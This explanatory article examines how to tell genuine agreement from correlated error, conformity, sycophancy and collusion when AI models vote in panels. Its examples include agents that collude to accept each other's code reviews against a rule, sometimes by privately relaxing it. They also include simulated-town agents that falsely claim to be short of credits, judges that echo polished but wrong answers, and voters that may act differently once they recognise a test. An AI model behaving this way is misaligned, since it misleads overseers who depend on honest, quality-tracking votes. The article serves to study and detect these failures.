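# Telling genuine agreement from sycophancy, groupthink and collusion when AI models vote

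## What an approval rate measures and five things that can produce a high one

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make many decisions by voting in groups. A developer puts the same question to a panel of several models or agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) and counts their votes. As with human juries and committees, if one member makes a mistake, the others will probably outvote that member. But some panels approve nearly everything, and then someone has to work out whether the proposals were good or the voting was flawed.

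Many panels judge the output of other models. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 pass or fail AI answers, assertion by assertion, by majority vote. Agents also review one another's work before it is accepted. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents each looked for bugs in a Python function and then voted ACCEPT or REJECT on the other's work. Agents pass rules too, so far mostly in simulations. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents ran simulated towns for 15 days. Any agent at the town hall could draft a proposal, and the eligible agents present voted on it. A proposal that passed could change the rules, move resources or punish a particular agent.

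### Votes, passes and thresholds

The approval rate is the share of individual votes cast in favour. Akkil and colleagues compute it over all proposals together. It reached 98% in a town whose agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pass rate is the share of proposals that pass, and it depends on the threshold of votes a proposal needs, which was 70% in the simulated towns.

The approval rate and the pass rate can move in opposite directions. For example, ten voters might consider ten proposals that each need 70% of the votes to pass. If five proposals get all ten votes and the other five get six each, 80 of the 100 votes are in favour, so the approval rate is 80%, but only half the proposals pass. If every proposal gets exactly seven votes, the approval rate drops to 70% and the pass rate rises to 100%. So a panel that "approved everything" may have had three in ten voters object every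 time.

Thresholds vary widely. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares rules that require 50%, 66% or all of the agents to agree. With the first set of votes above, a 50% rule would pass all ten proposals, while a unanimity rule would pass only five of them on the same votes. The approval rate is therefore the better starting point for an evaluator, who should still keep a full record of each voter's response to each proposal.

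Abstentions can also distort the figure. The agents in *Phantom Consensus* (2026) can vote to proceed, block or defer. If six of ten vote to proceed, one blocks and three defer, the approval rate is 60% when deferrals are counted and 86% when they are left out.

Lenient voters can also produce a high approval rate. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Claude passed 63.5% of assertions, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7% on the same material. A panel of three Claudes would presumably have given the same work a far higher approval rate than a panel of three Geminis.

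### Separate votes, visible votes and votes after discussion

In the simplest arrangement, each voter casts a private ballot, which is a vote made before seeing the other members' votes or arguments. The result is only a count of opinions the members already held.

A high approval rate can also arise when members see earlier votes before casting their own, which gives early voters more influence. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents voted for one another's answers. The group selected the answer that had received the first vote 67.8% of the time when agents could see the votes so far, and 54.1% of the time when they could not.

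Members may also talk before they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) separates a deliberation phase, in which people form and revise their judgments, from an aggregation phase, in which a voting rule turns those judgments into a decision. A secret ballot protects only the aggregation phase, when the members have already influenced each other. That influence is often desirable, because a voter that missed a flaw can hear about it from one that noticed it. Some experiments collect votes from the same agents both before and after they see each other's answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), agents answered alone in the first round, then revised their answers over two more rounds after reading their teammates' responses.

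### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the right one. Suppose also that the votes are independent, meaning that learning one voter was right does not change the chance that another was. Then adding voters, while keeping their number odd, raises the chance that the majority is right, and that chance approaches certainty.

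With five voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five models vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. All five would be wrong together with probability 0.2⁵, roughly once in 3,000 decisions, so a unanimous vote would be excellent evidence. If the five always vote alike, the panel is right 80% of the time, no better than one voter, and every mistake is unanimous.

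Private ballots do not guarantee independent votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that never affect one another can still be correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, or working conditions. Models have many common causes, since they have learned from overlapping data and, on a panel, usually read the same prompt and proposal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes.

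Fortuna and Bertalanič treat copies of one model as independent once the question is fixed, so their votes are correlated only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of proposals, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a kind of flaw it usually misses. Each copy is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five copies is right more than 99% of the time on the ordinary proposals but about 6% of the time on the misleading ones. That makes 81% overall, compared with 94% if the copies' errors were independent across all proposals. Adding more copies slowly lowers the overall figure towards 80%, and the misleading proposals pass with ever larger majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result. Once the theorem allows for misleading cases, the accuracy of even an enormous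 panel levels off at a point that depends on how often the shared evidence leads voters to the right answer.

The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists before anyone votes. This is safe to assume for code with a written specification, but much less safe for a new rule in a simulated town, where one voter may consider whether the rule is fair and another whether it conserves energy. An evaluator cannot tell whether a panel recognised a good proposal without first deciding what would make a proposal good.

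### Five causes of a high approval rate

Imagine that an agent proposes a code change to make a program faster, and that all ten members of a panel vote for it.

**Genuine agreement.** The members approve because the change is good. Each would approve it when voting alone, no matter who proposed it, and with nothing to gain from the others. Each would also vote no if the change broke the program.

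**Correlated error.** The change also removes a check on who may open a file, and all ten members overlook this. They make the same mistake without having communicated, colluded or tried to please anyone. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call one form of this "confabulation consensus", in which agents with similar training and the same anchors in their prompts repeat one wrong rationale, and the majority vote hides the minority that was right. Shared leniency has a similar effect. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority vote among 14 LLM validators caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs.

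**Conformity** occurs when a member changes its vote because of how the others voted or how it expects them to vote. In a group that deliberates, this is usually called groupthink. Conformity does harm when it spreads bad judgments, and *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that agreement among peers is more likely to move a model from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Conformity to expected votes is harder to detect because it can happen before anyone has voted. *Phantom Consensus* tests for it by asking each agent to guess, from the public comments, what the others privately believe, and by comparing those comments with the agents' private decisions.

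**Sycophancy** occurs when a member agrees, against the evidence, to please someone, who may be the proposer, the operator who runs the panel, or a fellow agent. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's role in the debate. A debater might give up a correct answer to match the others, or a judge might echo a confident, polished response that contains real errors. The debater's case overlaps with conformity, and the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) treats conformity to a group as distinct from sycophancy towards a user, and the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Conformity depends on how the other members vote, but sycophancy can occur even in a panel with one member because it depends on who wants approval.

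**Collusion** occurs when the members coordinate, openly or tacitly, on an aim other than the vote's intended one. In Cahyono's experiments, a rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving its complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters and the channel carried 200 at a time, so the only vote that complied with the rule was REJECT. But the reward usually favoured ACCEPT, and pairs drifted into accepting each other's work. Sometimes they agreed to this in their chat, and sometimes one agent privately relaxed the rule without any explicit deal, so a search for incriminating messages can find nothing.

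These definitions depend on what would happen under different conditions, so they yield predictions that an evaluator can test. The evaluator can have a member vote alone, hide the proposer's name, cut every channel between the members (including messages and memory of past dealings), or make the proposal worse and see whether approval falls.

| Cause of the high rate | Members cast private ballots | Proposer's name hidden | Every channel between members cut | Proposal made worse |
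|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | No change | No change | No change | Approval falls |
| Correlated error | No change | No change | No change | No change if the flaw lies in the shared blind spot |
| Conformity | Approval moves to what members think alone | No change | Approval moves to what members think alone | Approval falls only if the members whom others follow notice |
| Sycophancy towards the proposer | No change | Approval falls | No change | Little change while the name is visible |
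| Collusion | Little change if the deal came earlier | Approval falls if the deal favours certain proposers | Approval falls | Little change for proposals that the deal covers |

Genuine agreement and correlated error have identical entries in the first three columns. An evaluator who isolates the members, removes their names and turns off the chat eliminates the social causes, but may still mistake a shared blind spot for genuine agreement. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs to test the panel on proposals whose quality is already known, including some with flaws that this particular panel might miss.

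Private ballots and cutting communication channels affect collusion differently, because a member that has already promised its vote can still keep the promise in a private ballot. Cahyono found that wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every case, while deleting only part of it usually did not.

The private-ballot column also needs careful reading, because voting alone removes the group's arguments as well as its pressure. A member that votes no alone and yes after discussion may have given in to pressure or learned something, so a fair comparison gives the lone voter the same facts as the group. If a vote changes when an evaluator deletes ten comments, the model may also be reacting to a shorter prompt. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) distinguishes sycophantic conformity from what it calls contextual fragility, and uses controls without meaningful content to separate the effect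 of what peers wrote from the effect of the prompt's structure.

To detect sycophancy towards the operator, the evaluator has to vary the signs of what the operator wants, such as an instruction that stresses speed or praises past approvals. Hiding the proposer's name won't help with this.

Several causes can affect one vote, and they can interact. If ten members each defer to the same well-known proposer without communicating, their votes will correlate almost perfectly, and the correlation alone won't show whether the common cause was deference or a shared blind spot. The effects of separate interventions also don't simply add up. Suppose the first member approves to please the proposer, and the other nine, who would each vote no alone, copy the first. Hiding the proposer's name may then cut approval from 100% to zero, because the first member now votes no and the others copy that. Private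 ballots would cut it to 10%. Each intervention accounts for all or nearly all of the approval rate, because nine of the ten approvals depended on both deference and copying. To see this, an evaluator has to change one factor at a time and then both at once, using the same proposals and members. Cahyono's design does the first of these. Each intervention resumes the same saved history with one factor changed, so every pair of agents serves as its own control.

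## Whether near-unanimous approval is suspicious in itself

A 98% approval rate looks suspicious, and Akkil and colleagues concluded from it that voting in their Claude town resembled a rubber stamp. The town is a good case for testing this inference because they also published its rules, prompts and other outcomes.

Emergence AI, the company that built Emergence World, presented the study in May 2026. The study compares five towns with the same ten roles, starting resources and rules. One town ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models.

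Agents had a reason to want their proposals passed, because getting one accepted was one way to gain the influence they needed. But every prompt included advice to weigh each proposal's pros and cons and not simply vote for everything, and the founding constitution required independent judgment. The conflict mediator also had instructions to force the issue whenever the other agents agreed too easily.

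Despite this, the agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals with only about seven votes against. They adopted twelve measures on the first simulated day, including a tax on inactive agents, a reputation system and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to their constitution. (A news report by Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives 332 as the number of votes in favour, but it is the number of votes cast.)

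### What the bands assume

Akkil and colleagues read an approval rate below 55% as a sign of gridlock and one above 85% as a sign that approval has become a formality. They call the range in between healthy because it leaves enough agreement to pass proposals and enough dissent to suggest real deliberation. They present this as an interpretation and offer no data or derivation for either cut-off.

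The bands fit poorly with the towns' 70% threshold for passing a proposal, because the approval rate and the pass rate can differ. If every proposal in a town won 65% of the votes, the town would count as healthy but pass nothing. A town would count as gridlocked if half its proposals won every vote and the rest won none, even though it passed half of them.

A more serious problem is that the approval rate depends on which proposals come to a vote. A careful panel whose members approve 95% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones has an approval rate of 50% if half the proposals are good, which puts it in the gridlock band. If all the proposals are good, its rate is 95% and it looks like a rubber stamp. A careless panel whose members approve 90% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones has an approval rate of 75% when half the proposals are good, well inside the healthy band.

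The idea that healthy towns have dissent may still be partly right. A tax on inactive agents takes credits from some and gives them to others, so one would expect somebody to object. But this argument applies only to proposals of that kind and doesn't justify an 85% cut-off for all proposals. Akkil and colleagues also gave the towns no overall goal, so it is hard to tell how many of the 58 proposals deserved to pass.

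### How the town voted

Some of the agreement may have formed before voting began. The Town Hall Administrator, an LLM agent outside the population, reviewed each proposal for clarity and duplication, but not merit, and could ask its author for clarification. Other agents could also comment on a proposal, and its author could revise it. If authors used these comments to remove whatever the others disliked, the final vote would be close to unanimous even though agents had disagreed earlier.

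The votes were not private ballots in the sense used here, since agents could read each other's comments and talk to one another before voting. It is less clear whether they could also see the votes already cast, because Akkil and colleagues list a tool for reading a proposal in their appendix but don't say whether it showed a running tally. They have released the raw records of votes, proposals and tool calls, so an evaluator could check what each agent had retrieved before it voted.

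The rule for closing a vote matters too. Under the founding constitution, a proposal passed as soon as 70% of all agents supported it, and the proposer automatically counted as a supporter. In a town of ten, a proposal therefore needed only six more votes. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which fits this pattern, so about three of the ten agents never voted on a typical proposal.

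For each of the 58 proposals, nine agents besides the proposer could vote, giving 522 possible votes. If the 332 votes exclude the proposers' automatic ones, about 190 are missing. The approval rate would have been 62%, well inside the healthy band, if all the missing votes had gone against the proposals, and nearly 99% if all had gone in favour.

The true figure is probably much closer to the top of this range. If the order in which agents vote is unrelated to their opinions, closing the vote early shifts the approval rate by only a few percentage points. But supporters may hurry to the town hall while doubters put it off, in which case the vote closes before the doubters arrive. Records of when agents voted and which agents tended to be missing would help show whether this happened.

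Opposition was still very rare. With ten agents, four had to vote against a proposal to make 70% support impossible. All the opposing votes in the 15-day run would together have been enough to defeat one proposal this way, or perhaps two.

### One model and one run

All ten voters ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had different roles, personalities and memories, but a proposal whose wording appeals to one copy of a model will probably appeal to the others. Agents in the mixed town disagreed more, as one would expect if sharing a model makes agents more likely to agree. But they also lived with repeated theft and arson, so they may have had more to disagree about.

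The two Claude agents in the mixed town would make a better comparison. If they approved nearly everything there as well, the model may just be lenient. If they often voted no, the high approval in the Claude town more likely came from its proposals or from the other agents there. The released vote records should make this comparison possible, although two agents in one run is a small sample.

In other respects the Claude town did well. It was the only town to keep all ten agents alive with no recorded crimes. The Gemini town also kept all ten alive but had 683 crimes, while the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes but all its agents died within seven days. If the Claude town's laws produced its result, the votes for them look sensible.

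There isn't much evidence that the Claude town's laws caused its low crime. In the mixed town, under different laws and among far more violent neighbours, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, so the low crime seems to have come from the model. The agents in the Claude town were not always honest, however. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the credit records and found 18 cases there of agents claiming to be short of credits while holding unspent ones, more than in any other town. Their audit of vote-buying confirmed no completed deal there.

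The comparison with the other towns is also less firm than it looks. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but report one representative run, and they caution that specific numbers varied. Their blog post and paper also describe the voting differently. In the blog post, the Claude town had the highest participation, and the Grok, Gemini and mixed towns all had approval rates in the healthy band. In the paper, the mixed town had the highest participation and an approval rate near the edge of gridlock, while the Grok town had high approval on a small number of proposals.

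The technology site Kocpc reports approval rates of 80% for the Grok town, 73% for the Gemini town and 63% for the mixed town. If these are right, 80% could fit both descriptions of the Grok town, but 63% is hardly close to gridlock. Anyone using the other towns as a baseline should recalculate their rates from the released records.

### The paradox of unanimity

The rubber-stamp verdict draws on a more general intuition that people rarely all agree, so complete agreement suggests something has gone wrong. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, additional unanimous votes for a conclusion can make it less likely to be right, an effect known as the paradox of unanimity.

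Their main example is a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out the person they saw commit a crime. They estimate from experiments with simulated crimes that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They then suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or because police staff steer the witnesses. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

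Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone testifies. Three unanimous identifications raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but it then falls to about 52% by the thirteenth. If each witness recognises a guilty suspect only half the time, all thirteen would pick that suspect in about one in 5,000 unbiased line-ups. In a biased line-up, all thirteen would agree about a quarter of the time. Although biased line-ups are rare, they therefore produce nearly all cases of thirteen matching identifications, and those identifications are no evidence of guilt.

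Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital crimes, was supposed to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. Gunn and colleagues assume that a judge normally votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, regardless of guilt. If one trial in a hundred is biased and half of defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is about 59% after a vote of 23 to 0 to convict, compared with about 95% after a vote of 21 to 2.

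The two dissenting votes are reassuring because they show that the judges could dissent. Adding a panel member whose job is to object to everything wouldn't give an operator the same reassurance, because that member would vote no whether or not the others were biased.

### The calculation for a panel

The model carries over easily to a panel of AI voters. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that each member independently approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. With 1% probability, however, a hidden fault makes everyone approve. A bug might record every answer as a yes, for example, or the shared prompt might include a line that all the models take as an order to approve. If all *n* members approve a proposal, the probability that it is good is:

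(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.25ⁿ + 0.02)

The top line adds up the two ways a good proposal can win every vote, either from a working panel or through the fault. The bottom line does the same for a bad proposal.

| Unanimous votes | Probability that the fault is present | Probability that the proposal is good | Probability that it is good if members approve 99% of good proposals |
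|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 94% | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Ten unanimous votes are weaker evidence for a proposal than five, but still strong. A unanimous vote provides almost no evidence only when the panel is much larger. Even then it doesn't count against the proposal, because the probability that the proposal is good only falls back towards 0.5, where it stood before anyone voted.

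Unanimity counts against a proposal only if the fault is more common when proposals are bad. This could happen if proposers rig votes that they expect to lose. Gunn and colleagues make a similar point using a Roman-era pot that was made in either Britain or Italy. Contamination can cause false positives in the laboratory test for British clay. If 80% of contaminated pots come from Britain, a long series of positive tests eventually leaves the probability of British origin at 80%, because so many positives mostly show that the pot is contaminated.

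The last column shows that unanimity is more suspicious when the question is harder. If each member approves 99% of good proposals, a working panel of 30 will approve a good proposal unanimously about 74% of the time. If each member approves 80%, the panel will do so only about once in 800 cases. The fault is equally likely before the vote in both situations, but a unanimous vote gives little reason to suspect it when working panels are often unanimous.

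As a rough rule, unanimity becomes a serious warning when a panel without the fault would unanimously approve a good proposal about as rarely as the fault occurs. If the fault occurs 1% of the time, that point comes at about 21 voters if each approves 80% of good proposals, about 44 if each approves 90%, and about 460 if each approves 99%. Most AI panels are much smaller. For a panel of five or ten, a single unanimous vote shouldn't cause much alarm unless faults are common or good proposals usually split the members.

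However, no number of votes in the table pushes the probability above 0.99, because a bad proposal always has at least a 1% chance of unanimous approval. Gunn and colleagues give an example of the same limit from cryptography. A common test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so repeating it many times should make a wrong acceptance almost impossible. But a memory error might change the program so that it accepts everything. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, and no number of repetitions can bring the risk of a wrong acceptance below that. Likewise, adding voters to a panel does not reduce the risk of a fault that affects all of them.

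### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, didn't believe the result for police line-ups, though he found the mathematics interesting and granted that it has some relevance to real problems. He suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and he saw no data on police line-ups in the paper. He was bothered most by how readily people assumed that the mathematics applied to particular real situations.

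Gunn and colleagues do assume that the witnesses are independent, given whether the suspect is guilty and whether the line-up is biased. They concede that communication between the Sanhedrin's judges would have kept their verdicts from being fully independent. Their figures for a single witness come from experiments, but they have no data on how often groups of witnesses agree, which is what the paradox is about.

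In the panel example, suppose that members still approve 80% of good proposals on average, but that half of good proposals are clear and half are harder. Each member approves the clear ones 99% of the time and the harder ones 61% of the time. Everything else stays the same, including the 1% fault. After 30 unanimous votes, the probability that the proposal is good is now 0.97, compared with 0.53 before.

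The average hasn't changed, but the approvals now cluster on the clear proposals, so a working panel is often unanimous. Gelman's suspicion about the steep fall in confidence therefore seems right. That fall depends on assuming that every good proposal is equally hard to recognise, which is rarely plausible for guilty suspects or code changes.

Dependence between voters doesn't always make unanimity more trustworthy, however. Voters who share a blind spot can all approve a bad proposal, and a panel whose members always vote alike provides only as much evidence as a single voter. With the figures above, if such a panel voted yes, the probability that the proposal is good would be about 0.76, whatever the panel's size.

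A commenter on Gelman's post notes that if some feature of the suspect stands out, all the witnesses may pick the same person because of it, even when nobody ran the line-up badly. A panel of models might react in the same way to a confident summary at the top of a proposal. So the "fault" in the calculation need not be a bug or a conspiracy, and an evaluator can't rule it out just by checking the software.

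The general lesson of the paradox still holds despite the objection. An evaluator should ask how often a working panel would agree this completely, and how often a faulty one would. But the evaluator shouldn't apply the table's numbers to a real panel, because nobody knows that panel's fault rate in advance, and the answer depends heavily on how often good proposals are clear ones.

### When to expect unanimity

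In *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a University of Adelaide press release about the paradox, Derek Abbott, one of the researchers, says that witnesses who saw a criminal briefly are unlikely to all identify the same person. He would expect them to agree, though, if the suspect had held them hostage for a month.

Good proposals and good voters can produce near-unanimous approval. If a code change comes with a precise specification and tests that cover it, competent panel members should nearly always reach the same verdict, and a few dissenting votes would be more worrying than none. Near-unanimity is also likely when authors have already revised their proposals in response to comments, or when someone has filtered out the weak ones.

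Other common causes of unanimity are less reassuring. Copies of one model will often agree whether they are right or wrong. Voters can also come to agree just by reconsidering. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges were unanimous on 43.2% of 280 cases at first, and on 83.6% after each had reconsidered without seeing anything from the others. So a rise in agreement after discussion does not by itself show that the members pressured each other or that their arguments were good.

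Near-unanimous approval is more suspicious when the members usually disagree about similar proposals, when the proposals create winners and losers, or when the panel is large and diverse. It is also more suspicious over a long series of proposals than in a single vote, since a single proposal may simply have been obviously good. If the panel approves everything for weeks, either almost every proposal was good or the voters weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

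The Claude town faces this problem. If its members had approved good proposals 80% of the time, as in the example, about 66 of the 332 votes would have been against, even if every proposal was good. Only about seven were. So if the proposals were good, they must have been clearly good. And if members had voted against bad proposals 75% of the time, seven votes against would mean that at most one or two of the 58 proposals were bad.

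The agents may have written 56 good laws and almost no bad ones, especially if they dropped or repaired weak drafts before the vote. But they were legislating for a new town, they passed twelve measures on the first day, and some of those measures moved resources from one agent to another. It seems at least as likely that they would have approved many bad proposals too. The voting figures fit both explanations. To decide between them, an evaluator would have to submit some proposals known to be bad and see whether the agents vote against them.

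## Checking whether votes track the quality of proposals

A seeded proposal is one that an evaluator knows to be good or bad and mixes in with the ordinary ones. The evaluator then compares the members' approval rates for the good and bad seeded proposals. If they approve most of the good ones and few of the bad ones, their votes depend on quality, at least for the kinds of flaw planted. If they approve most of both, quality has little effect on their votes, though the test doesn't show why.

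### Two panels with the same approval rate

The overall approval rate can't replace this comparison, since it also reflects the mix of proposals:

approval rate = (share of good proposals × approval of good ones) + (share of bad proposals × approval of bad ones)

Very different panels can therefore end up with almost the same rate.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are good | 90% | 98% |
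| Approval of good proposals | 99% | 99.5% |
| Approval of bad proposals | 95% | 20% |
| Overall approval rate | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| Average approvals per voter for ten seeded bad proposals | 9.5 | 2 |

Both panels approve about 98% of the time, like the Claude town. But an approval from a member of panel A is almost no evidence that a proposal is good, because it lowers the chance that the proposal is bad only from 10% to 9.6%. In panel B, one approval lowers it from 2% to 0.4%. Deliberately submitting ten bad proposals is enough to tell the panels apart.

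Real judges can behave much like panel A. In *Beyond Consensus*, 14 LLMs judged feedback from other models on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy did not reveal this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passed 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, while one that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

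Seeding good proposals as well as bad ones matters because a panel that rejects everything would catch every bad one. Of the 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

An evaluator who knows both approval rates can rearrange the formula above to estimate what share of the ordinary proposals are good. This works well for panel B, where an error of one percentage point in the overall approval rate shifts the estimate by about 1.3 points. For panel A, the same error shifts it by 25 points, because the panel's members approve good and bad proposals at almost the same rate. *Beyond Consensus* applies a more elaborate version of this method, using feedback that five models wrote and human experts had already labelled. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 points, compared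 with 2.8 for the best voting rule. However, the method estimates only how many bad items were approved, not which ones, and it assumes that each judge's two approval rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback.

### How many seeded proposals to use

Testing a voter on ten bad proposals can show whether it is very lenient. A voter that approves 95% of bad proposals would approve at least eight of the ten about 99% of the time, while one that approves 20% would do so less than once in 10,000 tests.

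It takes many more to show that a voter is careful. Suppose a voter approves none of the *n* bad proposals it sees. The usual 95% upper limit on its true approval rate is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 proposals the limit is about 26%, and for 30 it is about 10%. For larger numbers of proposals, *n*, it is roughly three divided by *n*. To lower the limit to 5%, an evaluator would need about 60 bad proposals, none of them approved, and about 300 to lower it to 1%. Small samples also give imprecise estimates when a voter approves some proposals but not all. If it approves two out of ten, its true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

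Adding voters doesn't solve this problem. If ten members each reject the same ten bad proposals, the evaluator has 100 votes, and treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 3%. But if the members tend to notice and miss the same flaws, the 100 votes may provide little more information than ten, and the true limit is closer to 26%.

The variety of flaws also matters, because thirty proposals with the same arithmetic error mostly test whether the panel can spot that error. Spreading the thirty across ten kinds of flaw covers more ground, but three of each are too few to show that the panel reliably catches any particular kind.

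### Writing bad proposals

A bad seeded proposal should be persuasive enough that a careless voter would approve it, but its flaw should be clear enough that the right vote is not in dispute. For example, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had GPT-4o write short business proposals for simulated company boards, some sound and some with a single fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text. In some of the flawed proposals, the projected savings exceeded the department's whole budget. In others, the company would keep user data forever, in breach of privacy law, or let an AI agent spend without limit.

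A second GPT-4o prompt then checked each label against the text. This step is worth copying because wrong labels distort the result. If one in ten of the supposedly bad proposals is fine, a perfect voter will still approve 10% of them. But the checker was given the claimed flaw, and confirming a flaw is easier than finding one unaided. And since GPT-4o wrote, checked and voted on the proposals, a supposedly sound one could contain an error that GPT-4o doesn't detect. To test whether a panel's members all miss the same flaws, an evaluator should get some flaws from other sources, such as human experts, past failures or a model from a different family.

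An evaluator can also take a real proposal that experts consider sound and damage it in one place, for example by deleting a spending limit. One fresh copy of each voter then votes on the original, and another votes on the damaged version. Since the two versions have the same topic and style, the evaluator can examine just the pairs in which the vote changed. If the damage made no difference, about as many votes would change from no to yes as from yes to no. Six changes in the same direction and none in the other would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

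Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so it helps to include some proposals with natural flaws too. Finding these takes a lot of expert time. For *Beyond Consensus*, experts needed an estimated 200 hours to label feedback from five models.

### What the simulated boards approved

Mao and colleagues' final set contained 77 texts of known validity, each presented once as the work of a human and once as the work of an AI, for a total of 154 proposals. Each board consisted of five instances of GPT-4o with the same instructions about their attitude to AI, and decided by majority. The members did not discuss the proposals, but they all read the same analysis by an AI adviser.

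The table shows the share of proposals each board passed. Some proposals would have handed executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest concerned ordinary operations.

| Attitude of the board | Sound proposals | Flawed proposals | Flawed proposals on AI agents | Flawed proposals on operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 95% | 58% |
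| Never mentions AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13% | 17% |

The boards treated sound proposals almost identically and differed mainly on flawed ones. If 98% of proposals were sound, the trusting board would pass about 97% of all proposals and the sceptical board about 96%. These overall rates don't show that the trusting board passes nearly six times as many flawed proposals as the sceptical one.

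The neutral board's results are perhaps the most worrying, because its members had no instructions to favour AI. They were comfortable using AI tools but avoided strong opinions about them, yet they approved 95% of the flawed proposals to hand decisions to AI agents. An evaluator who planted flaws only in proposals about ordinary operations would have missed much of this weakness.

Members also rated each proposal's risk from 1 to 10. On proposals about AI agents, the trusting members rated the flawed ones about 4.9 on average and the sound ones about 3.8, so they seem to have noticed some difference, but not enough to vote against the flawed ones. Ratings like these can help an evaluator distinguish a voter that can't see a flaw from one that sees it but sets too low a standard.

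The experiment is limited because it used only 37 different flawed texts, one model played every role, and a poor analysis from the adviser could have misled all five members at once. The paper's title refers to a separate experiment, in which LLMs screening job applicants tended to prefer those who expressed no caution about AI. Mao and colleagues suggest that such screening could produce boards that trust AI too much, but they did not simulate a board hired this way.

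### When voters recognise the test

Seeded proposals can give misleading results if voters can tell them apart from ordinary ones. A model may read a proposal more carefully when it looks like a test, which makes the panel seem better at judging quality than it is. A seeded proposal might stand out because it is too short, comes from an unfamiliar author or contains an absurd flaw. Agents with memory may also recognise one they have seen before.

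To check for this, the evaluator can show a separate copy of the voter's model ten good seeded proposals and ten good ordinary ones, and ask it which are seeded. If it gets 15 or more of the 20 right, which happens by chance only about 2% of the time, the seeded ones are recognizable. The proposals should all be good because the model might recognize bad seeded ones by their flaws.

If half the proposals suddenly become terrible, agents that remember previous votes may grow stricter, so it is safer to spread the bad ones out, even though the test then takes longer. On a live panel, the evaluator also needs a way to stop an approved bad proposal from taking effect.

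### When quality depends on values

Members can treat proposals very differently without tracking their quality. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied this using a modified version of GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a fishery. Five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, wrote laws as short Python programs and enacted them by majority vote. An agent that could not get enough fish, and had no savings to cover the shortfall, was permanently eliminated.

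The agents enacted 531 of 2,171 proposals in the main experiment, or about 24%. They passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits and 23.4% of welfare measures, but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named a member to be removed. So the agents weren't approving everything, but these rates don't show that they judged the laws well.

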